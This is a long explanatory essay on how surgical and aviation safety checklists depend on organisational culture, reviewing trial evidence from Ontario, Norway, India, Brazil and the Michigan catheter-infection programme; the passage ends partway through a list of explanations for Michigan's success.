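# Why safety checklists depend on organisational culture, and what this means for AI development teams

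## What do safety checklists and questionnaires do, and what is organisational culture?

A safety checklist is a short list of steps or prompts that a team confirms at a fixed point in its work. A safety questionnaire is a set of questions about risks and safeguards that a team or supplier answers in writing, usually for a reviewer. Airlines and hospitals rely on checklists, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use both. Deaths fell sharply in some hospitals that adopted a surgical checklist but did not measurably change in others that adopted the same one. Many researchers attribute the difference to organisational culture, which is roughly how people in an organisation habitually behave and what they expect of each other.

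### One operation, three pauses

The World Health Organization's manual for its Surgical Safety Checklist (WHO, 2009) recommends that hospitals put one person, often a nurse, in charge of the list. The nurse stops the team three times. At the first pause, the patient is still awake and confirms their identity, the operation (a hernia repair, for example), the site (the right groin) and their consent. The nurse looks for the surgeon's mark on the skin, then asks the anaesthetist whether the machine and drugs are in order and whether the pulse oximeter, a clip that reads oxygen in the blood, is working. The nurse also asks whether the patient has a known allergy, a likely airway problem or a risk of losing more than half a litre of blood.

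The next pause comes just before the first cut. Everyone in the room, including students, gives their name and role. The surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse each agree aloud that this is the right patient, operation and site. The team confirms that the patient received antibiotics within the last 60 minutes and that any scans the surgeon needs are on display. The surgeon then describes the critical or unusual steps and estimates how long the operation will take and how much blood the patient will lose. The anaesthetist raises any worries about the patient, and the nursing staff report on sterility, equipment and any other concerns. On a routine day, each of these answers can be a single sentence.

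Before the patient leaves the room, the nurse states which operation the team performed, because the plan may have changed during surgery. The nurse also confirms the count of instruments, sponges and needles, reads the specimen labels aloud and notes any faulty equipment. Finally, the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse discuss their main concerns for the patient's recovery.

That makes nineteen items, and WHO wants each pause to take no more than a minute. Most items check a fact, such as whether the sponge count is correct. A few (the introductions, the surgeon's account of the critical steps and the discussion of recovery, for example) have no correct answer to tick and are there to make people talk. The blood-loss question serves both purposes. The nurse asks the anaesthetist at the first pause and the surgeon at the next, because surgeons do not consistently tell their colleagues about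 that risk. WHO tells hospitals to adapt the list to local practice but to keep the items that make people talk, and expects the list to do far less good if staff only fill it in on paper.

### Three ways a list can work

Checklists are best known for helping people remember. *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b* (Conroy, Faught and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes slips from mistakes. A slip is a lapse in something a person does automatically, caused by distraction, tiredness or the ordinary limits of memory. A mistake is a failure of judgement, often caused by inexperience or poor training. Checklists guard against slips, which the guideline describes as the more common kind of error in medicine. They can do this for someone working alone. For some forms, such as a check of a radiotherapy plan before treatment, the guideline even recommends that one person fill in the form without the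 colleague who drew up the plan.

A checklist can also give a team a shared picture of the task. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a study for NASA that included observation of 42 airline crews over 72 flights, lists eight purposes of a cockpit checklist. These include helping the pilot's recall, letting crew members check each other's work and keeping everyone "in the loop". In the operating room, an anaesthetist who hears that the surgeon expects heavy bleeding can have extra intravenous lines and blood ready before the first cut.

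The remaining benefit is that junior staff get an approved moment to object. Speaking up means telling someone with more authority about a doubt, an error or a hazard while there is still time to act, which usually requires interrupting. At the pause before incision, a nurse with a worry does not have to interrupt, because the question is on the list and it is the nurse's turn to answer. WHO also supports the person running the checklist in stopping the team until it has dealt with a step. It acknowledges that this may "alienate or irritate" the others, and advises hospitals to choose that person carefully.

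These benefits depend on other people to very different degrees. One conscientious person can get the memory benefit alone. Building a shared picture requires colleagues to stop what they are doing, listen and answer honestly. Objections depend on other people the most, because a junior member has to believe that objecting is safe and a senior member has to be willing to stop.

How a hospital should use a checklist depends on whether the gains come from the items or from the conversation. Catchpole and Russ (2015), in *The problem with checklists*, point out that if the benefit comes from the items, a hospital should press for every item on every occasion. If it comes from the conversation, the exact items may hardly matter, and a hospital that audits ticks could penalise teams that skip a box but hold a good discussion. A team with poor communication could also complete every item and get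 no benefit.

### From the cockpit to the operating room

Pilots use checklists in two ways. With a "do-list", one pilot reads out an item, the other carries it out and announces the new setting ("flaps—15"), and they move on to the next. With the "challenge-response" method, the crew sets up the aircraft from memory and then uses a list to confirm the critical settings. Degani and Wiener explain that most airlines prefer challenge-response, or a combination of the two, because the list backs up work the crew has already done, so a step is left undone only if the crew misses it twice. A do-list has no such backup, and after an interruption the crew can easily fail to notice a missed item. The WHO list is mostly used to confirm steps. For example, the patient should already have received antibiotics before anyone asks about them.

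The usual origin story of the safety checklist begins on 30 October 1935 at Wright Field in Ohio, where the Boeing Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, took off, pitched up too steeply, stalled and crashed. The crash killed the pilot, Ployer Hill, an experienced test pilot on his first flight in the aircraft, and Boeing's test pilot, who was standing by to advise. The investigating board, whose findings appear in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash*, ruled out structural and engine failure and found that the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose, was still locked. The board thought it improbable that any pilot would notice this in time, and left open whether the crew forgot the lock, released it only partway, or released it properly and had it jam. In a recollection on the Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935* page,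 the surviving co-pilot said that neither he nor Hill had unlocked the controls.

After the crash, the Army Air Corps concluded that human memory was the limiting factor, and its staff wrote checklists for takeoff, flight, before landing and after landing. The crash made checklists standard, but scattered versions of the practice already existed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013) traces them back to a 1911 Army rule that the pilot and the mechanic inspect an aircraft independently before every flight, and to British squadron notes from 1918 that read much like a modern checklist.

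The story of a skilled crew who forgot one known step, and a piece of paper that fixed the problem, understandably appealed to doctors, but Catchpole and Russ think much was lost when medicine adopted it. Even on the B-17, the checklist was only part of the remedy. Engineers also had to redesign the flap and landing-gear levers because pilots confused them. Aviation and medical checklists also differ. All 13 normal and emergency checklists for an Airbus A319 fit on one folded, laminated sheet. They average seven tasks each, no task takes more than three words to describe, and a pilot can check each one on the spot, with no boxes to tick and nothing to sign. The first edition of the WHO list had 21 tasks of up to 16 words, involved several people at once and included items that nobody could strictly "check". A US government list for preventing catheter infections even included the instruction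 to "empower staff". Catchpole and Russ argue that checklists are not traditionally good at starting a general team discussion, and that such items work only where people already communicate well.

Degani and Wiener found that an airline's "culture", by which they meant things like management style, supervision and punishment, shaped how its pilots used checklists. On the Boeing 757, one airline required 50 checks between engine start and takeoff, while another required 13. A third airline had 81 for its DC-9s, and its pilots complained of poor checklist discipline on short routes. Some pilots elsewhere checked only what they called the "killer items". In one 15-month period, US investigators named checklist misuse among the probable causes of three accidents.

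### What changes when the answers are written down

Somebody answers a questionnaire at a desk, often days before or after the work, so it doesn't make the team pause during the work as a checklist does. The person who reads the answers may never meet the team.

*Neither magic bullet nor a mere tool* (Kocman, Stöckelová and colleagues, 2019) examines how two British hospitals used a "boarding card", a one-page checklist for emergency abdominal surgery. The card served several purposes, which sometimes conflicted. Clinicians could use it to "stop and check" in the moment, without keeping a written record. It was also an audit tool for a third party, which meant staff had to find time afterwards to record what they had done. Safety questionnaires are almost entirely audit tools.

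A questionnaire can still jog the memory, since a question about backups may remind an engineer that there aren't any. It builds a shared picture only if several people work on the answers or read them. It takes more for an objection to have an effect, because the writer must be willing to put bad news on paper, and the reader must notice it and have the power to hold up the work. Unlike a nurse counting sponges, the writer also has a reason to make the answers look good. Conroy and colleagues suggest that people may complete a list more carefully if they know someone will audit it, while Catchpole and Russ warn that signatures can encourage gaming and give managers a false view of safety. Both effects seem plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on what happens to people who report a problem.

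### Culture, climate and psychological safety

Safety culture means the shared habits, beliefs and incentives that determine how an organisation treats risk in daily work. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) dates the idea to the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, which showed that the way people ran a plant could override its written procedures. European aviation adopted the idea later, having relied on training, cockpit design and procedures until a runway collision in Milan in 2001 and a mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002.

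Safety climate is a narrower term for how staff perceive safety at a given moment. The same paper likens climate to a person's mood and culture to personality, which is more stable and harder to change. Psychological safety is narrower still. It is a team's shared belief that members won't be punished or mocked for asking questions, admitting errors or objecting. A team can lack it even in an organisation that spends heavily on equipment and training, as when nobody in an operating room contradicts the surgeon.

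Researchers measure all of these mainly by survey. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, developed a survey with two universities that has 48 questions under eight headings. These include management commitment and risk handling, and another heading, "just culture" and reporting, concerns fair treatment of people who report errors. Staff respond anonymously to statements such as "My colleagues are committed to safety". In surveys of psychological safety, members of a single team respond to similar statements, for example about whether colleagues would hold a mistake against them. Researchers then look at both the average response and how far the members agree.

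A survey on one date captures climate better than culture. A neutral answer may mean that the respondent has no view or would rather not give it, so the EUROCONTROL method follows the survey with confidential workshops. The people who feel least safe have the most reason to be guarded, so the worst teams may well score better than they should.

### The claim and its main rival

In 2009 the sociologist Charles Bosk and three colleagues published "Reality check for checklists" in *The Lancet*. Two of the colleagues, Peter Pronovost and Christine Goeschel, had worked on the programme that made checklists famous, a campaign against catheter infections in Michigan's intensive care units. The press had credited the programme's success to a simple checklist, a flattering account that Bosk's group disputed. In a passage that Kocman and colleagues quote, they said the error was to assume that "a technical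 solution (checklists) can solve an adaptive (sociocultural) problem".

A tool or a known procedure can solve a technical problem, but an adaptive problem requires people to change how they behave. If doctors forget a step, a checklist may be enough. If they knowingly skip it and the nurse who sees this stays silent, the checklist changes nothing until the nurse speaks up and the doctor listens. Penn Today's *Hospital Checklists Need a Reality Check, According to Penn Collaborative Study* recounts that Bosk also cited a 17-year-old girl who died in 2003 after a transplant of the wrong blood type, in a system that already had checklists for blood type. The article's preferred comparison for hospital care was airline baggage handling, which also uses checklists and still loses suitcases. Its answer to what a simple checklist achieves was "on its own, not much", which Nichols quotes in *Reality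 Check for Checklists*.

The claim to test is therefore that a list prevents harm only under certain conditions, chiefly that people speak up, leaders respond well, the team enforces a standard of work, and someone keeps looking for failures that aren't on the list. WHO said part of this from the start, warning that a checklist could breed "discontent and antagonism" without visible leadership.

The claim that checklists depend on culture can explain any result, which is a weakness. Kocman and colleagues observe that enthusiasts credit the checklist when it succeeds and blame its users when it fails. Someone who believes culture matters can similarly blame a bad culture whenever a checklist fails. The claim is meaningful only if researchers measure the cultural conditions separately from the results.

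The main alternative to the cultural explanation is that the early benefits were overstated. When a study compares results before and after a checklist is introduced, any improvement that was already happening (a secular trend) counts as an effect of the checklist. If much of the early success came from such trends, the checklist had less effect than it seemed to, and culture isn't needed to explain why later hospitals failed to reproduce the results. The conditions that favour checklists are also well known by now (training, local adaptation, feedback, support from senior staff), but Catchpole and Russ note that hospitals that provide them still do not reliably see better results, which is hard to explain on the cultural account.

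The two explanations predict different results. If conditions matter, hospitals whose teams carry out the checks properly and speak up should do better than others using the same list. If the early results were inflated, careful studies should find small effects almost everywhere, whatever the culture. Both explanations could also be partly true, with the list bringing a modest benefit to only some teams.

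## Do checklists prevent harm, and why do the trials disagree?

Much of the enthusiasm for surgical checklists comes from one study of eight hospitals, in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and rural Tanzania. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tracked 3,733 adults and older teenagers having any surgery except heart surgery. They then introduced the WHO checklist and tracked another 3,955 patients in the same operating rooms. The share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the share who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

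Five years later, a much larger study found almost no improvement. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used health records from 101 hospitals to compare 109,341 operations before the checklist with 106,370 after it. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but either change could have been due to chance.

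### Two before-and-after studies

Both teams compared the same hospitals before and after they introduced the checklist, with no control group, but the conditions were very different. Each of the eight hospitals had a local investigator to lead the project and an administration that had agreed to support it. The researchers told each investigator where care was falling short, visited every site, and introduced the checklist in only one to four operating rooms per hospital. In Ontario, the provincial government announced that it would publish each hospital's compliance rate from July 2010, and more than a third of the hospitals started using a checklist that April. Nearly all of the hospitals ran an educational programme, but the province did not require team training and hospitals chose their own approaches.

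The results from individual hospitals in Haynes and colleagues' 2009 study suggest how the list may have worked. At one hospital in a poorer country, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, mostly because wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The share of patients there who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, so the list seems to have reminded staff to do a step they already knew. At a hospital in a richer country, staff were already completing all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients, and this figure did not change. Complications still fell, from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better conversation in the operating room could explain that, but so could chance or an improvement that was already under way.

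Haynes and colleagues thought a background trend over time was unlikely to explain the results, because the study lasted less than a year and a large US surgical database showed no substantial change in 2007. They also considered the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to work better when they know they are being studied. Having an observer in the room made no difference to the results, but this is only partly reassuring, since staff could know about the study even when no one was watching.

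The halving of deaths also depended heavily on the four hospitals in low- and middle-income countries, where the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four hospitals in high-income countries it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant. Ontario's hospitals therefore had less reason in 2009 to expect their deaths to halve than the overall result suggested.

### Working the Ontario numbers

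Urbach and colleagues reported the change in deaths as an odds ratio of 0.91. Because deaths were rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two risks, so the risk of death fell by about 9%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 0.80 to 1.03. The true effect could therefore be anywhere from a 20% fall in deaths to a 3% rise.

A halving of deaths would be a ratio of about 0.5, far outside the Ontario interval, but a smaller benefit could fall inside it. Atul Gawande, the surgeon whose team helped WHO develop the checklist, gives an example in *When checklists work and when they don't*. He reports that 74 hospitals run by the US Veterans Administration, which serves former members of the armed forces, introduced the list with a day of team training, and deaths fell by 18% compared with controls. That is a ratio of 0.82, just inside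 the interval.

Gawande called the Ontario study underpowered, meaning too small to detect a real effect reliably. Urbach and colleagues had said that inadequate power could not explain their failure to replicate the earlier results, given more than 200,000 operations. A standard formula shows that each was right about a different effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change between two death rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of operations needed in each period is:

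n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With death rates of 0.71% and 0.65%, the formula requires roughly 294,000 operations in each period. The Ontario study had about 108,000, so it had only about a 40% chance of detecting a fall of that size. The true requirement is higher, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes (known as clustering), so each extra patient adds less information. To detect a fall of 18%, the formula requires only about 62,000 operations per period, and far fewer for a halving. The study was therefore large enough to reliably detect the effects people had been promised, but not a fall as small as the one it observed, about 60 fewer deaths in more than 100,000 operations.

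Critics also objected that the Ontario study included many minor operations. About 61% of its patients went home the same day, compared with about 10% in the eight-hospital study, and a fifth of its operations were on eyes. Comparing the two studies' death rates directly is therefore misleading. The mix of operations matters less for the size of the effect, because well over nine-tenths of the Ontario deaths were among patients who stayed in hospital. Their death rate fell by about 8%, from 1.71% to 1.58%. This was very close to the overall fall and, like it, not statistically significant. Percentage falls are still only roughly comparable between studies, because a checklist can prevent a larger share of deaths in some kinds of surgery than in others.

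The complication figures are harder to compare. In the 2009 study, a trained data collector at each hospital looked for complications full-time. Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative codes, and acknowledged that these may have hidden real changes. In the coded data, the odds of a complication more than doubled among day patients after hospitals introduced the checklist. The checklist is unlikely to have caused this increase, which may reflect how hospitals recorded these cases.

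### Programmes that added support

Several large programmes reported results much closer to the 2009 study's than to Ontario's. In the Netherlands, six hospitals adopted SURPASS, a set of 11 checklists with nearly 100 items covering a patient's care from before the operation until discharge. The proportion of patients with at least one complication fell from 15.4% to 10.6%, according to a summary of the study by the US law firm Patrick Malone Law. Gawande reports that deaths fell by 47% compared with controls, after almost a year of work to introduce the checklists. But SURPASS involves far more work than the WHO checklist's three one-minute pauses, so its success is only indirect evidence for the WHO checklist.

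Scotland introduced the WHO list as part of a national safety programme, with local champions at every hospital and several years of monitoring. The 2024 review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths. The death rate fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the list was introduced, by 0.069 points a year while hospitals were introducing it, and by 0.019 points a year afterwards. There was no such improvement among patients who did not have surgery, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is unlikely to explain the fall. The comparison cannot separate the checklist's effect from that of other changes in surgery over the same years, including the rest of the safety programme.

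In South Carolina, hospitals could join a programme that offered coaching, team training and support from other hospitals. Its results are disputed in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), a debate between two pairs of surgeons. Alex Haynes and Gawande, who defend the checklist, report that deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in the hospitals that completed the programme and did not fall in the others. David Urbach and Justin Dimick, who think the checklist is being hyped, report that deaths across the whole state did not change. Both can be true, but hospitals decided for themselves whether to join and whether to finish, so the programme may not have caused the fall.

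### A trial that randomised the starting order

Random assignment avoids this problem because chance decides who gets the checklist. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues ran a "stepped-wedge" trial in two Norwegian hospitals, reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015). In this design, every group eventually gets the checklist, in an order chosen at random. Five surgical specialties worked as usual for three months and then switched to the checklist one at a time, three to four weeks apart. The researchers could compare specialties that had switched with those still waiting, and a trend affecting everyone should have shown up in both.

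Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%. The second figure excludes 820 operations in which the team skipped some or all of the checklist's three parts. Urbach and Dimick object to this exclusion, with good reason, since teams may skip the checklist in precisely the cases that go badly. But the paper also reports the rate with those operations included, and at 12.4% it still shows most of the fall.

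The groups were not well matched, however. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, notes that patients in the checklist phase had different kinds of surgery and anaesthesia and were more likely to be emergency cases. Orthopaedics, for example, rose from 33% of operations to 55%. Drawing lots among five specialties cannot balance the groups as well as drawing lots among thousands of patients would. After Haugen and colleagues adjusted for the type of surgery, the patients' health and the date, the odds of a complication were still nearly twice as high without the checklist, but this calculation again used only the completed lists.

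The death rate fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been chance. Nearly all of that drop came from the smaller hospital, where the rate went from 1.9% to 0.2% among about 1,100 patients, so the overall result depends on very few deaths.

Urbach and Dimick call this the only published randomised study of checklists, but the 2016 review also describes one from India. Researchers randomly assigned 700 patients at one hospital to surgery with or without a checklist. Deaths, bleeding and wound problems were less common with the checklist, but the total complication rate did not differ between the groups. The patients did not know which group they were in, but the surgical teams did, and a team that uses the checklist for one patient may well remember its contents when operating on the next patient without it.

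### When coaching worked and deaths did not fall

The best test of whether checklists succeed when staff receive enough support is a large randomised trial that provided the support and checked that staff received it. Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues, including Gawande, ran such a trial in Uttar Pradesh and reported it in *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India* (2017). The WHO checklist covers 28 practices, such as washing hands and giving oxytocin, a drug that reduces bleeding after birth. The researchers matched 120 government health centres in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to receive the checklist and eight months of coaching. Their results cover 157,145 births.

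The coaches made an average of 42.1 of the 43 planned visits to each centre. They encouraged staff to use the list and helped them identify obstacles, while more senior coaches worked with the centre's managers. After two months, independent observers in 15 of the pairs found that birth attendants with coaching carried out 73% of the practices being checked, compared with 42% among those without it. Yet 15.1% of births in the coached centres ended in the mother's death or serious illness, a stillbirth or an early newborn death, compared with 15.3% in the others.

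The confidence interval for that comparison ran from a 17% reduction in harm to an 18% increase, so it narrowly includes the 15% reduction the researchers had hoped for. Most of the harm they counted was illness the mothers reported themselves. This could in principle have masked a change in deaths, but separate analyses of deaths also found no significant difference.

The benefit may have been lost between detecting problems and treating them. Coached staff measured mothers' blood pressure more often, but they did not give more magnesium sulphate, the drug that prevents seizures in women whose blood pressure is dangerously high. The programme provided no clinical training and no supplies apart from paper copies of the list. Semrau and colleagues mention gaps in skills, medicines and the care of complicated cases among the possible reasons for the result. They also point out that some practices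 remained uncommon even with coaching, such as proper hand cleaning, which staff did in only 35% of births, and that the gains faded after coaching ended. Four months later, birth attendants were using the list at 17% of admissions, down from 57%.

The Brazilian trial raises a similar problem in better-equipped surroundings. In *A cluster randomised trial of a multifaceted quality improvement intervention* (2015; full paper in *JAMA*, 2016), Cavalcanti, Bozza and colleagues randomly assigned 118 intensive care units to usual care or to a programme with a daily checklist, goals set for each patient on ward rounds, and someone to remind doctors about those goals. Staff followed the programme well. They improved on four of the seven care practices measured, for example by leaving fewer patients with urinary catheters, and their ratings of teamwork and safety climate rose. In-hospital deaths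 were 32.9% with the programme and 34.8% without it, but there was no clear difference after adjusting for how ill the patients were and for each unit's earlier death rate (odds ratio 1.02, interval 0.82 to 1.26).

The results in Norway were nearly the reverse. Complications fell after the checklist was introduced, but a companion study found no improvement in safety culture, though teams said they could handle complex situations better. Neither trial disproves the cultural explanation. Norwegian teams may have started with a culture good enough for the checklist to work, and the Brazilian survey may have measured only a temporary change in mood. But culture and patient outcomes did not improve together in either randomised trial.

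Good implementation is therefore not enough. A checklist has to change what staff do, and those changes have to improve what happens to patients. Coaching and an open culture help mainly with the first step. The second also depends on whether the list addresses what is killing patients, and whether the hospital has the drugs and skills to act on what staff find. Checklists may prevent harm more easily in operating rooms than in rural maternity care or intensive care, since giving an antibiotic before the first cut directly reduces infections. That could be why the Norwegian result was better, though it is hard to be sure because the trials tested different lists in such different places.

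### The argument about hospitals that were already improving

Urbach and Dimick doubt the large effects partly because of their size. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues note that a halving of deaths would exceed the combined effect of every item on the checklist, and that North American hospitals already had to do much of what it lists. They also cite a 1999 paper, with Gawande as first author, as evidence that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths.

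Their main objection is that the successful group might have done better anyway. A South Carolina hospital that finishes a demanding voluntary programme probably has energetic managers and staff who want to improve, and its death rate might have fallen without a checklist. Comparisons between patients can have the same problem. In one Dutch hospital, staff completed the whole list for only 39% of operations. Urbach and colleagues report that the odds of death for those patients were less than a quarter of what they had been before the checklist. For patients whose teams did not use the list at all, the odds were 57% higher than before. Leaving a checklist unused is very unlikely to make surgery more dangerous than it was when nobody had one. More likely, staff skipped it for the sickest patients, particularly in emergencies, and the patients with completed lists were healthier to begin with.

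The pattern also appears outside the Netherlands. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a 2026 audit of a neurosurgery centre in Nepal, found that staff had not filled in the list for 38% of emergency operations. A study that counts only completed checklists would leave out many of the centre's most urgent cases.

Selective publication can also distort the evidence. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist and three had significantly more. With 101 hospitals, chance alone would produce two or three significant differences in each direction. If only the six hospitals with fewer complications had published their results, all the published results would have favoured the checklist.

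Haynes and Gawande reply "We do not disagree" to the criticism that checklist studies simply identify "improvers", but add that even motivated teams need a tool. They also point out that in South Carolina, the hospitals with the largest gains in teamwork had the largest falls in deaths. They would expect this if the checklist works through communication, but one would also expect it in hospitals that were getting better at many things at once.

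Defenders of the checklist argue that Ontario's government order, which came with little support, produced paperwork rather than proper use of the checklist, and that Urbach's team measured the effect too soon. Gawande compares the study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but a hospital's own figures are a poor guide to what its teams do. In the Veterans Administration programme, deaths took three months to start falling and then continued to fall for a year. On that timetable, the benefit would have been just beginning in months four to six, the period Urbach's team examined.

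The critics' complaint about timing could also be made against the 2009 study, which began collecting results in the first week of checklist use. Gawande's answer is that eager leaders can change a few operating rooms in weeks, while a whole province needs longer. That is reasonable, but Urbach and colleagues got similar results when they tried longer and shorter periods. They also found no difference in results between hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and so were presumably keener on it, and those that adopted it late. However, the adoption date is a crude measure of enthusiasm when so many hospitals were working to the same government deadline.

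Researchers have not reached agreement since. *Transforming surgical care and safety*, a 2025 review of poorer countries, credits the WHO checklist with reducing errors and saving lives. *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery*, from 2026, also links checklists to fewer complications and deaths across many kinds of surgery. Both are narrative reviews, in which the authors choose which studies to discuss. They are a useful guide to current opinion among surgeons, but weaker evidence on this question than the randomised trials.

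### When "it was badly implemented" can be tested

Lucian Leape, a former surgeon and a pioneer of patient safety research, wrote the editorial that accompanied the Ontario study. In a 2015 interview for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD*, he says Ontario treated the checklist as a simple thing, when its purpose is to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety. He says this requires surgeons to change how they treat their colleagues. His editorial called for major funding for groups of hospitals to learn from one another. He admits to "a very strong bias" in favour of checklists, and recalls thinking "there must be something wrong with this study" when he first saw the results.

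He may be right about Ontario, but Urbach's team had no direct observations of how well surgical teams used the list, so nobody can now compare hospitals that used it properly with those that only ticked the boxes. Without that comparison, his explanation can't be tested and only protects the theory, as it does for the enthusiasts whom Kocman and colleagues describe. Urbach and colleagues complain that hardly any of their critics considered that checklists might be less effective than the early studies had suggested.

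Reactions to the Brazilian trial show the same habit. AHRQ (2017) took the recent failures to show that success relies on "many external and internal factors beyond checklists". That is surely true, but the Brazilian units had goal-setting, reminders, good adherence and a better safety climate. The statement would fit any result unless someone specifies which factor was still missing.

The claim that a checklist failed because it was badly implemented is testable when researchers define good implementation in advance and measure it without knowing how the patients fared. Semrau and colleagues came close to this by counting the coaching visits and sending independent observers to watch births. Their records rule out the explanation that the coaches stayed away or that staff ignored them. A critic could still argue that 73% of the practices was too few. To test that, researchers would have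 to specify what level is enough and then check whether health centres that reach it do better.

Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019), in *Causal analysis of world health organizationʼs surgical safety checklist implementation quality*, applied the idea to the Norwegian trial. They hypothesised that high-quality use of the checklist improves specific steps in a patient's care, and that these improvements then reduce complications. This claim is easier to disprove than Leape's because either stage could turn out to be wrong. This kind of analysis still has the same problem as the Dutch evidence, because teams may use the checklist best on the patients who need it least.

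Randomising the support would avoid that problem. Every hospital in a trial could receive the same checklist, and some, chosen at random, could also get team training and coaching. Energetic hospitals would then be spread across both groups, so selection could not easily explain a larger fall in deaths in the supported group. If the supported hospitals used the checklist better but their patients died just as often, defenders of the checklist would have to look for the fault in the checklist itself or in the care that follows it.

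## Why did a programme that worked in Michigan add so little in England?

In 2009 England set out to copy the Michigan campaign against catheter infections, which Bosk's group had insisted was far more than a checklist. More than 200 intensive care units joined the English version, called Matching Michigan, and their final infection rate nearly equalled Michigan's. But units still waiting to join improved just as fast as those already taking part, so the programme seems to have added little to an improvement that was already happening. The simplest explanation is that English hospitals had already adopted most of the practices it promoted. Researchers who visited the units also found distrust of the government agency in charge and large differences in local leadership, which may explain why some units that still had room to improve did not.

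### What the Michigan units did

A central line is a tube that a doctor inserts into a large vein, with its tip near the heart, to deliver drugs and fluids. It can let bacteria straight into the blood. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) cites an estimate of 80,000 such infections a year in the United States, causing up to 28,000 deaths in intensive care. For decades most doctors thought these infections were inevitable, according to Chopra and Shojania (2012).

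The Michigan programme, known as Keystone, began in October 2003. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University ran it with the state's hospital association, and hospitals joined voluntarily. According to *Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011), each unit had to promise a letter of commitment from the hospital's chief executive and a team with at least a doctor, a nurse, someone to manage the data and a hospital executive. The team leader, usually a nurse manager, had to set aside about a tenth of their working time.

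Units worked on their culture first. Staff took training in safety, looked for hazards in their own unit and tried to learn from one of them each month, with the executive's support. They also began using a daily goals sheet to help doctors and nurses communicate. They turned to central lines only after this. The checklist covered five practices: washing hands, cleaning the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, using full sterile barriers such as large drapes, avoiding the vein in the groin where possible, and removing lines that the patient no longer needed.

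Each unit stocked a cart with everything a doctor needs to insert a line, so nobody had to search for supplies. A nurse watched the insertion with the checklist in hand and, except in an emergency, could stop a doctor who skipped a step. Staff discussed on daily rounds whether each patient still needed a line.

Part of Keystone's benefit may have come simply from hospitals buying chlorhexidine. When the programme began, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included it in their central-line kits. The programme's leaders wrote to the chief executives asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 56 hospitals did, 43 of them on their central-line carts.

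The units joined weekly conference calls for the first six weeks and regular calls after that, and they met in person every six months. Infection-control staff from outside the intensive care units counted the infections, and each unit received its own rate alongside anonymous figures for the others.

Before the programme, the median unit had 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a central line for one day). Within three months the median was zero, and it stayed there for the remaining 15 months of the study. The drop to zero is less dramatic than it sounds, because the median unit had reported only two infections in the whole baseline period. The mean, which also reflects the worst units, fell from 7.7 to 1.4. After adjusting for the size and type of hospital, Pronovost and colleagues estimated that infections fell by 66%.

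Pronovost and colleagues had no comparison group, however, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no baseline data, mostly because they had started the programme immediately. When the researchers looked only at the 53 units with continuous data, the estimated fall was larger, at 85%. They also lacked the money to watch staff inserting lines, so they could not say how closely staff followed the checklist.

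Later studies with control groups suggest that the programme did have an effect. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) summarises two of them. In the first, deaths in hospital fell in 95 Keystone hospitals compared with 364 others in the surrounding region, although the decline in deaths within 30 days was not significantly different. In the second, researchers randomly assigned hospitals elsewhere to the programme and found that infections fell faster than the existing trend. The randomised trial is the stronger evidence, but it can't show how much of Michigan's improvement would have happened without Keystone.

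### Six explanations, written afterwards

In 2011 two of Keystone's leaders, Goeschel and Pronovost, worked with three social scientists to explain its success. They proposed six mechanisms:

1. Hospitals copied each other. Forty units signed up at first, others followed, and eventually it looked bad to stay out. Sociologists call this tendency of organisations to become alike "isomorphism".
2. The units became a community. As many as 500 people attended the residential workshops, which came to include a cocktail hour and T-shirts listing every hospital, and the participants gradually took over most of the agenda.
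3. The leaders persuaded staff that infections were a problem people could solve. They told the story of Josie King, an 18-month-old who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection, and showed how widely infection rates varied between units.
4. The tools changed how people worked together. A well-stocked cart showed that the hospital had put resources behind the effort, and the checklist gave a nurse the unusual job of supervising a doctor.
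5. Units could compare their infection rates with everyone else's and did not want to fall behind.
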